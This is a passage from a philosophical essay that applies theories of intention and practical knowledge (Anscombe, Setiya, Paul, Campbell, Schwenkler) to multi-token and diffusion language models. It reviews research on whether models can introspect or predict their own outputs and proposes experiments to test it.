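Kieran Setiya has a different explanation of how such a belief could be justified. The agent knows how to do the thing, and knows that she will do it if she intends to. This knowledge lets her form the intention and the belief in one step, without relying on her senses. Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, replies that even a skilled agent sometimes fails. A man may be able to paint a wall a perfectly uniform yellow, and believe that he is doing so, but he can't know it without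 seeing how the paint is going on.

Some philosophers also doubt that intending requires belief. In Davidson's example, a man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may be making all ten intentionally, although he knows only that he is trying. *Why Cognitivism?* finds none of the standard arguments for cognitivism compelling, including the one from how people express their intentions. In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark takes the middle position that someone who intends to do something always believes she will do it, but that the belief is not part of the intention.

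### Inferring what one is doing

Paul (2009), in *How We Know What We're Doing*, argues that intentions are not beliefs and need not include any, but that they do provide evidence about what a person is doing. A woman who knows that she intends to make tea and that the stove works can infer, often unconsciously, that she is making tea. Paul counts the result as knowledge without observation because the woman doesn't learn what she is doing by watching herself.

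But people don't seem to rely on evidence in this way. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, points out that it would be odd to ask someone who is intentionally drinking her coffee what her evidence for this is. Paul could reply that people make these inferences unconsciously. A follower of Anscombe would also object that knowledge of this kind is not the cause of what it understands, because the intention produces the action and the agent then draws a conclusion about it.

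Campbell avoids this separation by arguing that practical knowledge contains an intention in the way that ordinary knowledge contains a belief. Suppose I think I am drinking my coffee but have picked up your cup. When you tell me, I not only revise my opinion about whose coffee it is but also put your cup down and pick up mine. If I am also spilling some of the coffee, I may know this too, but only as an onlooker would, because I don't intend to spill it.

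Most philosophers hold that all knowledge involves belief, so Campbell needs a different account of knowledge. She adopts John Hyman's view that knowing a fact is being able to use it as a reason, and suggests that either a belief or an intention can give someone this ability. Critics object that a judgment can be knowledge only if its correctness depends on the facts. Campbell thinks this requirement applies to beliefs but not to intentions, which set a standard for what the agent does.

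### Knowledge that guides an action

Richard Moran and several other philosophers interpret Anscombe's "cause" as formal cause, meaning that the agent's knowledge makes her movements into one action. Schwenkler's *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'* gives the example of Vashti, who moves her hand to crack an egg, which she does to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Her understanding of what she is doing connects these as means and ends, an order that the movements of her hand and the egg don't have by themselves.

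Davidson's carbon copies are a problem for this interpretation as well. If the man can make the copies intentionally without knowing he is making them, his knowledge can't be what makes the action intentional. Schwenkler accepts that people can act intentionally without knowing it, and that they sometimes know what they are doing only through perception. God's knowledge could create something out of nothing, but people have to work with existing material, which may not behave as they expect.

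Schwenkler therefore thinks that knowledge is practical because of what the agent does with it. A painter uses what he sees of the wall to keep the colour even, so his knowledge of the wall helps to produce the colour. Someone who is just watching may see the same thing, but her knowledge has no such role. This answers the objection about perception but weakens Anscombe's phrase "without observation", which for Schwenkler rules out only knowledge that is entirely passive.

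Another view is that practical knowledge is productive because of the agent's know-how. A trained typist who decides to type a sentence can do so, whereas someone who had never seen a keyboard would achieve little by making the same decision. But know-how isn't the full explanation, because the typist still has her skill when she is asleep. Schwenkler distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing what is happening when one does it.

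Li argues in the 2026 paper on observation that perception is part of practical knowledge. Anscombe treats a writer's eyesight as only an aid. But a writer with her eyes shut still feels the pen against the paper, and Li doubts that she could write with no senses at all. This example alone doesn't settle the matter, because she might need feedback to write but not to know what she is writing.

Li's main argument draws on Adrian Haddock, who holds that knowledge of one's own action combines self-awareness and perception in a single act. Suppose a man discovers that he has been ringing a bell. He might reason that someone is ringing it and that he is that person, so he is ringing it. Someone who rings a bell intentionally can also perceive it, but she doesn't have to identify herself as the person ringing it. Haddock says that she perceives the bell the way an agent does, not the way a bystander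 does. Li finds this too vague and develops it with Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that perceiving is a way of interacting with the world.

### Four tests

These theories suggest four tests for a representation inside a language model:

1. Cause: Does the representation help to produce the output?
2. Correction: If the two differ, does the system change the output or the representation?
3. Description: Does it represent the output as something, such as an answer to a question, or only as a string of words?
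4. Ownership: Is it the agent's own?

No published work seems to apply these tests to multi-token or diffusion models, so the answers below are an analysis.

| | Cause | What changes to fit | Description | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk after multi-token training | Plausible for later words, but untested | The representation, during training | Possibly broader than words | Part of the model |
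| Draft tokens, checked exactly | No effect on the model's tendencies | The draft | Words only | May come from another model |
| Diffusion model's kept tokens | Yes | The rest of the text, unless revision is possible | Words only | Program, user or network may place them |
| Diffusion model's blanks | Yes, within a step | Usually the prediction | Words, and probably some concepts | Computed by the network |

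The trunk's hidden state always helps to produce the next word, so the cause test is only interesting for information about later words. Ma and Rui's experiment with rhymes showed that Gemma-3-27B could use such information, but no one seems to have repeated the experiment on a model with multi-token training. Drafts fail the test because exact checking leaves the probability of every text unchanged. He, Welleck and Fried found that a diffusion model's predictions for its blanks help to determine the words it writes, so these predictions do better on the test than drafts.

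Even when a representation causes the output, it may do so in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes him nervous, and the nervousness makes him shake, so he does what he intended, but not intentionally. Likewise, under a loose checking rule, drafting "boy" makes the story more likely to include a boy, but only because the rule lets some errors through.

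An intention also has to cause the intended action fairly reliably. Newstead emphasizes that, for Anscombe, failure to carry out an intention has to be the exception. If a supposed intention to raise one's arm rarely led to raising it, we wouldn't call it an intention to do so. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for a rhyme, even the larger models usually failed to produce the new rhyme. That success rate would be low for an intention, though an artificial change may be less effective than the model's own preparation.

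Draft tokens also fail the correction test, because the program replaces any that the main model rejects. A program that accepted every draft token would avoid these replacements, but its text could then never differ from the draft, so a mistake in performance would be impossible.

The trunk is harder to judge. Training corrects its predictions to match the text, but a representation might play a different role after training. Suppose the hidden state represents a woman leaving through the window, but the program samples "door". If the model then writes that she leaves through the door, it may have revised an estimate, or it may have changed its plan, as a shopper does when he crosses butter off his list because the shop has none.

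A researcher could look for cases in which the model returns to its original ending after being diverted from it. She could identify a state that leads to a story in which a woman escapes through the window, force the word "door" into the story, and see whether the model writes that the door is locked and returns the woman to the window. The prompt would have to leave the ending open, because otherwise the model could get the ending from the prompt.

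In standard diffusion, the rest of the text has to fit the words the program has kept. When LLaDA writes "The answer is 3" before its working, the answer can guide the working, as a shopping list guides a shopper. But the answer is also part of the text, so the answer could be wrong even if the working is accurate. If the program allows revision, it can change the answer instead. In either case, a rule outside the network determines which tokens can change, whereas Campbell's coffee drinker puts the cup down because of what she intends.

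A model about to refuse a request illustrates the description test. A head that drafts "I'm sorry" represents two words, which could also begin a letter of condolence. A hidden state might instead represent a refusal, however the model words it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found features at a diffusion model's blanks, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts that are also broader than particular words.

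To test this, researchers could collect refusals with many different openings, look for a state they share before the first word, and check whether changing it makes the model comply. Such a state would still fall short of Vashti's understanding of her cooking, because she also knows the reason for each step. To match that, the state would also have to explain why the model apologizes, for example because an apology is a polite way to refuse.

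Where a representation originates doesn't settle whether it is the model's own, because a shopper can adopt a list that his wife wrote. The trunk's states originate in the model, but a separate network can write the drafts. In a diffusion model, a person can also put a word such as "Answer:" into the text, and the network processes it in the same way as a word of its own. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, sets a higher standard for ownership, requiring that an agent be able to recognize an action as its own and to endorse or disown it. None of the experiments on drafts or blanks measures this.

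It is also unclear what the intention would belong to. Frankish (2024) considers three candidates in *What are large language models doing?*: the abstract model, a physical copy running on a server, and the short-lived activity of a copy during one conversation. A plan for the end of a story seems to belong most naturally to the activity during one conversation, although every copy has the skill that produces it.

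### Where the theories disagree

Draft heads fail Anscombe's tests but fit Paul's account surprisingly well. A head uses the trunk's hidden state to predict what the main model will write, and its first draft is usually right. If the hidden state were an intention, the head would be inferring the model's action from that intention, as Paul's account describes. Removing the head doesn't change the text. This wouldn't matter to Paul, who doesn't require knowledge of an action to produce the action, but for Campbell it would show that the knowledge is not practical.

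Velleman's account requires an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. A draft under a loose checking rule comes close, but it lacks the desire for self-knowledge that makes Velleman's agents do what they expect to do. Training can have a partly similar effect. When Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit trained a whole translation network together with its heads, the model became easier for the heads to predict. But this resulted from training, not from a motive in the finished model. Bratman's objection also applies here, because predictable repetition would make the heads' predictions come true as well as any plan would.

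Schwenkler's view is more favourable to diffusion models that can revise their text. Such a model has to reread what it has written, which would count against it if practical knowledge had to be independent of perception. For Schwenkler, rereading could be part of practical knowledge if the model used it to bring the text closer to a goal it already represented. Li would add that the model must read the text as its writer. Li explains this through self-consciousness, so a model without consciousness could not meet the condition, however well it revised.

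On the know-how view, the important changes may be in the model's weights. A model that always ends its German sentences correctly has a skill, whether or not it represents the final verb in advance. Multi-token training could therefore strengthen one component of practical knowledge by improving the model's writing, even if the model represented no more than before about the sentence it is writing.

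If "cause" means formal cause, experiments that change a hidden state can't settle the matter. They show that one event brings about another, whereas Moran and Schwenkler ask what makes a series of events one action. The experiments are still relevant to Schwenkler's version, because he also requires the knowledge to guide what happens.

### Does a random draw rule out choice?

Keshet argues that drawing a word at random is not a choice, because a language model does not deliberate, weigh the alternatives or commit to one of them. In his view, different answers to the same prompt show that the process is random, which is not enough to make the model the author of an action. Keshet discusses models that predict the next token, but his argument would also apply to diffusion models, which also draw words at random, though in a different order.

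One reply is that the random draw may determine the wording without determining what the model does. Suppose a model begins its response with "Sorry", "I can't" or "Unfortunately", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and refuses the request 99 percent of the time after each. The draw then largely determines how the response begins, but the network's probabilities make a refusal almost certain.

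*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction in its formal definition of intention. In one of its examples, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a submarine doesn't receive the signal, picks a direction at random and hits a mine, the spy did not intentionally cause this, even though he wanted it to happen. By the same reasoning, a model would not intend a word selected only by chance, but it might intend a refusal that its own computation made almost certain.

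The draw can also count as part of the agent. Ward and colleagues represent an agent that acts randomly as one with a fixed rule and a private source of random numbers. People sometimes leave a choice to chance deliberately, and someone who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good restaurants still goes out to dinner intentionally. But she decided to use the coin, whereas a developer or user sets up the random draw for a language model.

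Keshet would reply that a model that refuses reliably is still not committed to refusing. He also says that free will depends on acting for reasons and owning one's actions, and does not require randomness. So the random draw can't be the main thing that keeps a model from being an agent, and turning it off would not make the model one. Keshet's case rests mostly on the claim that a model's states have no meaning for the model itself.

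### Can training on text produce aims?

Keshet compares a language model to a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. He argues that training a model to predict text teaches it statistical patterns in how people use words, but doesn't give it an understanding of the words or reasons of its own. This objection also applies to models trained to predict several tokens at once or to fill in blanks, because neither kind of training gives a model a new reason to write anything.

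Frankish is more willing to attribute mental states to the models. He uses what he calls a shallow theory of the mind, based on Daniel Dennett's work. Under this theory, a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to predict its behaviour. He asked ChatGPT several questions about the novelist Honoré de Balzac, including where Balzac's bride was on their wedding day and which town an admirer should visit. The answers were all consistent with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Frankish concludes that language models have millions of beliefs.

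On Dennett's approach, we should ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs. Frankish finds no need that a language model would satisfy by informing or warning anyone. He compares the model to a chess computer, which doesn't play for pleasure or to pass the time. We can predict the computer's moves by supposing only that it wants to play chess. Similarly, he argues, a language model has a single basic desire, to play "the chat game", in which the player has to give informative, truthful, relevant and clear replies.

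Frankish considers whether the game ChatGPT plays might be to predict the next word, rather than to chat. He thinks this interpretation would be much less useful, because we would have to ascribe to it very detailed beliefs about sequences of words before we could predict anything. In his view, a system trained to predict text can have an aim other than predicting text. On this account, ChatGPT wrote that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it wanted to play the chat game and believed that this was a good move.

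This gives Anscombe's question "Why?" an answer, but ultimately the same one for everything the model writes. Frankish would also have to ascribe the same beliefs and desires to a next-token model, a multi-token model and a diffusion model that gave the same replies, even if only one of them had represented its reply in advance. Their differences in design matter only on what he calls deep theories, which treat beliefs and desires as internal states that cause behaviour.

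Keshet rejects the shallow approach, arguing that treating a system as if it had beliefs may be useful even if those beliefs mean nothing to the system. Frankish's argument from needs can also be questioned. He traces human needs to our nature as living things that survive and reproduce, but people also want things that serve neither purpose, such as to finish a poem. So a process that selects for one result can produce creatures that aim at others. This means that a language model's training doesn't rule out its having aims of its own, though it doesn't show that any model has them.

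Frankish also admits that if we considered only what people say, we might interpret them as playing the chat game too. We ascribe more desires to them because their words fit with the rest of their behaviour. A language model that also operates software has more behaviour to explain, so his argument is strongest for models that only chat.

Ward and colleagues' definition offers a test for particular aims. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would find a different action just as good, provided that action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he could get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so the money was his aim. He would still burn down the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was a side effect.

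A model might explain a proof to a student and stop when she says she understands it. Her understanding may have been its aim, but a player of the chat game would also stop, because further explanation would no longer be relevant. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need a case in which the best move in the game leaves the student confused.

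## Can a model say what it is about to write?

Someone writing a letter can usually tell you what she will write next. A language model might be unable to do this, even if it has a hidden state that represents its next sentence and helps produce it. For the model to tell you what it will write, that state would also have to influence the model's statements about itself.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found a clear gap between what a probe can detect in a model's hidden states and what the model can report. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open next-token model, nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the hidden states of one sentence, and asked the model which one they had altered. Early in training, a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt picked the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model itself was right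 11.1 percent of the time, which is chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time. The probe beat chance even on a network with random weights, so a probe's success is little evidence of what a model can report.

A state can also guide a model's behaviour before the model can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of fictitious characters with hidden preferences. One character might care more about a washing machine's noise than about its price. The researchers never trained the model to describe these preferences. Partway through training, its choices already matched the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

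### What a test has to rule out

A model can correctly predict its own words without any special access to them. After "She opened the", any reader might guess "door". General facts about language models also help. Asked for the first word of its answer, a model could say "The" because many answers begin that way. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that what language models say about themselves is generic. It found that a generic report did better on average than the models' self-reports. When a model received a record of its own past behaviour, it also predicted itself less well than an outside analyst with the same record.

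Models may also repeat the way people describe themselves. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times while revising it, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was most likely imitating human writers. Gemini's claim that it had chosen a simple rhyme scheme is closer to the truth, since the rhyme in the first two lines influenced the later ones, but it could have learned this by reading the poem.

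### Two definitions of introspection

Researchers usually call the ability to report one's internal states introspection, but they disagree about what counts. For Comșa and Shanahan, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. In their example, Gemini was running at a low temperature, the setting that controls randomness. It had no direct access to this setting, but it described its recent replies as consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. The temperature had affected the replies, which in turn affected the estimate, so the report meets their definition. Inferring an internal state from one's own output can therefore count as introspection under this definition.

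In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reject this definition. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can then say whether she has a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. They require privileged access, meaning that a model must learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

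Song and colleagues asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures, and no better than chance.

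The condition about computation matters for upcoming text because anyone with a copy of a next-token model can find its twentieth token by running the network 20 times with the randomness off. A model that could name that token after one run would need less computation than that. It would still lack privileged access if an outsider could guess the token from the prompt with as little computation.

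*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds two stricter conditions. The state has to influence the report internally, not through words the model has already written. The model also has to represent that it is in that state before it reports it. If a researcher stimulates a network so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having recognized anything about itself. Similarly, a model that is about to write "window" might answer "window" to almost any question.

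### Asking models to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by having two models predict the first model's behaviour. They fine-tuned the first model to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They found the correct answer by giving it the prompt in a separate run. They then fine-tuned a second model on the first model's behaviour and asked it the same questions. If the first model relied only on the prompt and on general patterns in its behaviour, the second should do about as well.

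| Model whose behaviour they predict | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, it still predicted itself accurately, so it wasn't just repeating a fixed description of itself. But the two models differ in many ways, and a close relative of Llama might have predicted Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o did.

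The method failed on long outputs. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out what they would write and then deriving the property in question. For example, a model might choose an option internally and then classify it as short-term. This is feasible for an answer of a few words but much harder for a story. The questions are also hypothetical, so the model can't be reporting a plan for a text it is already writing.

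In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a question and asked each to name a particular word of the answer it would give, without writing any reasoning first. The models named the exact word 38 to 60 percent of the time. It is unclear how far ahead they were predicting, because the main text describes positions up to the tenth word but the appendix lists only the first three. The prompt also gives "The", a likely first word for many answers, as an example of a properly formatted reply.

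Across several tasks, these models predicted their own behaviour better on average than other models predicted it. This is weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' comparison, because the other models had no training on the behaviour they were predicting.

In another experiment, Naphade and colleagues used words that the model couldn't infer from the questions or from general facts about language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with a randomly assigned label, from a set of 50, as the first or second word. They then asked it "What will my first word likely be?" and the same about the second word. They had asked neither question during training. After fine-tuning, the model was better at naming the labels it had learned to write.

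But the model had just learned to respond to each question with its label. When the same question appears inside a question about the model's first word, this habit alone could produce the right reply. The researchers also limited the model's output to the 50 labels. They attribute the result to models learning to treat their answers to prompts as answers to introspective questions about those prompts. Asking for the second word would be a better test if each answer began with two different labels, because habit alone would then produce the first label.

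In another of their tasks, GPT 5.2 had to predict a decision instead of a word. Without writing any reasoning, it predicted how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length. These predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than the answers it gave when asked to decide immediately. This might be knowledge of its general course of action, such as telling the truth, but not of the words it will use.

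However, asking a model for a prediction may make it consider the dilemma more carefully. In Qwen3-32B, the request spread the network's attention over more of the prompt, and the researchers suspect that this broadens its analysis of the dilemma. A useful control would be to ask the model what some other careful reasoner would decide. If this worked equally well, the model would not need to know anything about itself.

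### A "reality check"

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that current evidence doesn't establish introspection in a strong sense. Like Song and colleagues, they require privileged access, but they also require what they call second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation of the model's own state and not just from the state itself. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold might report reliably, but it would not be monitoring itself in this sense.

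Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which researchers compute a label for each text from a model's hidden states, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new texts. They found that simple classifiers did about as well using only the input vectors for the words, before the network had processed them, so success may not require access to the hidden states. In one case, a classifier that received just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 percent, compared with 46 percent for Llama 3 70B. In another, they trained the probe that defines the labels on randomly shuffled data, so the labels no longer followed the texts' meaning. The model then did little better than if it had always guessed the most common label.

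Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' models may have privileged access, but they do not accept that the models pass the second test, because a model can simulate its own answer without representing anything about itself.

This objection is less serious for Anscombe's account than for theories on which people know their minds by inspecting them. A writer asked what she will write next can answer by deciding what to write, without examining her intention. A model that works out an answer in order to report it might resemble her, if the answer it reports also determines what it writes. The experiments by Binder et al. and Naphade et al. can't show that it does, because they obtain the prediction and the text in separate runs.

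Experiments that plant a concept in a model's hidden states have given mixed results. In Lindsey's best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the prompt raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent. However, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models often noticed a planted concept but misnamed it, most often as "apple". Singh and colleagues also found that models confused planted concepts with instructions in the prompt.

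### Which predictions could reach a report?

No one seems to have published a self-prediction test on a diffusion model or on a model chosen for its multi-token training. Claims about what self-prediction each design would allow therefore rest on analysis rather than test results.

If developers discard the extra heads, the model can't use the heads' predictions to report what it will write, because nothing computes them. Keeping the heads isn't enough, because the main model receives accepted drafts only as text, even though a head may propose "climbed" while the main model is still choosing "window". DeepSeek's extra module shares its input vectors and output matrix with the main model, but its results don't flow back into it. Nor do the results from the registers that Gerontopoulos and colleagues add to a text. A developer could paste the draft tokens into the prompt, but the model would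 then know the forecast only from reading it there.

The trunk is more promising, because later positions can use its stored results. Next-token models already seem to use this route. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it didn't belong, and the model described the word as an accident. When he also added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on its state before the word appeared as well as the text.

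Suppose multi-token training adds information about "climbed" to the hidden state at "the". If a user interrupts to ask what the woman will do next, the model can use that state while processing the question. How useful the state is depends on the layer where the information appears, because each layer can use only what the layer below has computed at earlier positions. Parallel heads need the information only at the top of the trunk. If it first appears there, a later position can use it only in the first head, which is the last layer before the output, whereas if it appears halfway up, many layers can use it to compose an answer.

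Atkinson and colleagues' results suggest that it matters how early in the network information appears. As their model's descriptions of its preferences became accurate, the information about those preferences moved five or six layers earlier. A 40-layer model also described its preferences much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40. They suspect that the information has to appear early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. Multi-token training might therefore help a model to write without helping it to report what it will write.

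A diffusion model can fill in a report and the text it describes together. For example, a program could give the model the report "She will leave by the □", followed by a story that contains "She climbed out of the □". If the program fills the story's blank first, the model can complete the report by reading the story. If the program fills the report's blank first, the report works like an instruction that the story has to fit. The report would then help bring about what it describes, but the model would still have to read the report.

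If the program fills both blanks in the same step, it draws the two words independently, so the probability that they match is:

*P*(match) = Σₓ *p*(*x*) *r*(*x*)

Here *p* gives the probabilities for the story's blank and *r* gives those for the report's blank. If both give "door" and "window" a probability of 0.5 each, the words match half the time. If both give "window" 0.9 and "door" 0.1, they match 82 percent of the time. Frequent matches therefore require the network to give the same word a high probability in both places before the program has written either. The network may have already selected "window", or the prompt may have made it the obvious choice.

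### An experiment to separate reading from foreknowledge

A copy of a next-token model that reads a text computes the same hidden states as the copy that wrote it, so comparing the two can't separate a reader's prediction from an author's knowledge. A better experiment would compare two runs in which the visible text is the same but the hidden states differ. It could work as follows:

1. Train two copies of a model further on the same text, one with next-token loss and the other with an added multi-token loss, then remove the extra heads.
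2. Write pairs of story openings that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as whether a woman is called Anna or Marta. With the randomness off, keep the pairs in which the model has one woman leave through a window and the other through a door.
3. Follow both openings with the same two sentences, which call the woman "she" and don't mention how she leaves. Then block all later positions from using the cached results for the opening.
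4. Continue each story twice from this point. In one continuation, let the model finish the story. In the other, ask how the woman will leave.

The two copies would need to write equally well. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) suggests this is possible, since it describes a way to train a next-token model to predict further ahead without making its next-token predictions worse. But the training in this experiment would also have to change the hidden states at ordinary tokens, because those are the states a report could use.

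Anyone with only the two shared sentences would guess right about half the time. With 400 stories, chance would rarely produce a score above 55 percent, so a clearly higher score would mean that the model was using its hidden states. The researcher should also check whether the endings still differ when the opening is blocked. If they don't, the model was going back to the opening to choose the ending, as most of Ma and Rui's models went back to the rhyme word, and its hidden states for the shared sentences contained no choice to report.

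In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) uses a related control with planted states. He questions models before they write anything and again after they finish a task. In one version of the later test, he removes the task and the model's output from the context, so the model can't answer by reading them.

A high score would leave one other explanation. The hidden states might contain only the name "Anna", and the model might work out the ending from the name when someone asks. To test this, the researcher could suppress the features for "window" in the hidden states of the shared sentences. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses such interventions to distinguish planning a rhyme in advance from improvising it at the end of the line. Here the researcher would check both the ending and the answer:

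| What changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ending and answer | The model can report a state that helps to produce its text |
| Ending only | The state helps to produce the text, but the model can't report it |
| Answer only | The model reports a forecast that plays no part in its writing |
| Neither | The model chooses later, or stores its choice in another form |

The model should answer with a letter, A or B, whose meaning varies from story to story. Otherwise, suppressing "window" might only make the model less likely to say that word. The researcher should also check the middle layers for the answer, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of detection there that faded before the output.

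Multi-token training would have helped if the copy trained this way answered more accurately and if the intervention changed both its ending and its answer more often. The experiment should vary the distance to the ending, from perhaps two tokens to sixteen. An advantage only at the shortest distances would suggest that the model can report its next few words but not how its story will end.

Both copies might need practice at answering such questions. The researcher could train them equally on other stories and then test them on new choices, such as which drink a man orders. Fine-tuning may create an ability instead of revealing one, as Singh and colleagues point out, but a difference between the copies would still be informative because both would have had the same practice.

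A standard diffusion model keeps no hidden states between steps, so the researcher would have to block the answer's access to the opening within a single step. She could add a blank for the answer and let it draw on the unwritten part of the story but not on the opening. She would record the model's candidate for the answer, turn it back into a blank so it couldn't influence the story, and let the program finish the story. If the candidate predicted how the woman leaves better than the shared sentences alone would allow, the information must have come from the hidden states at the story's blanks.
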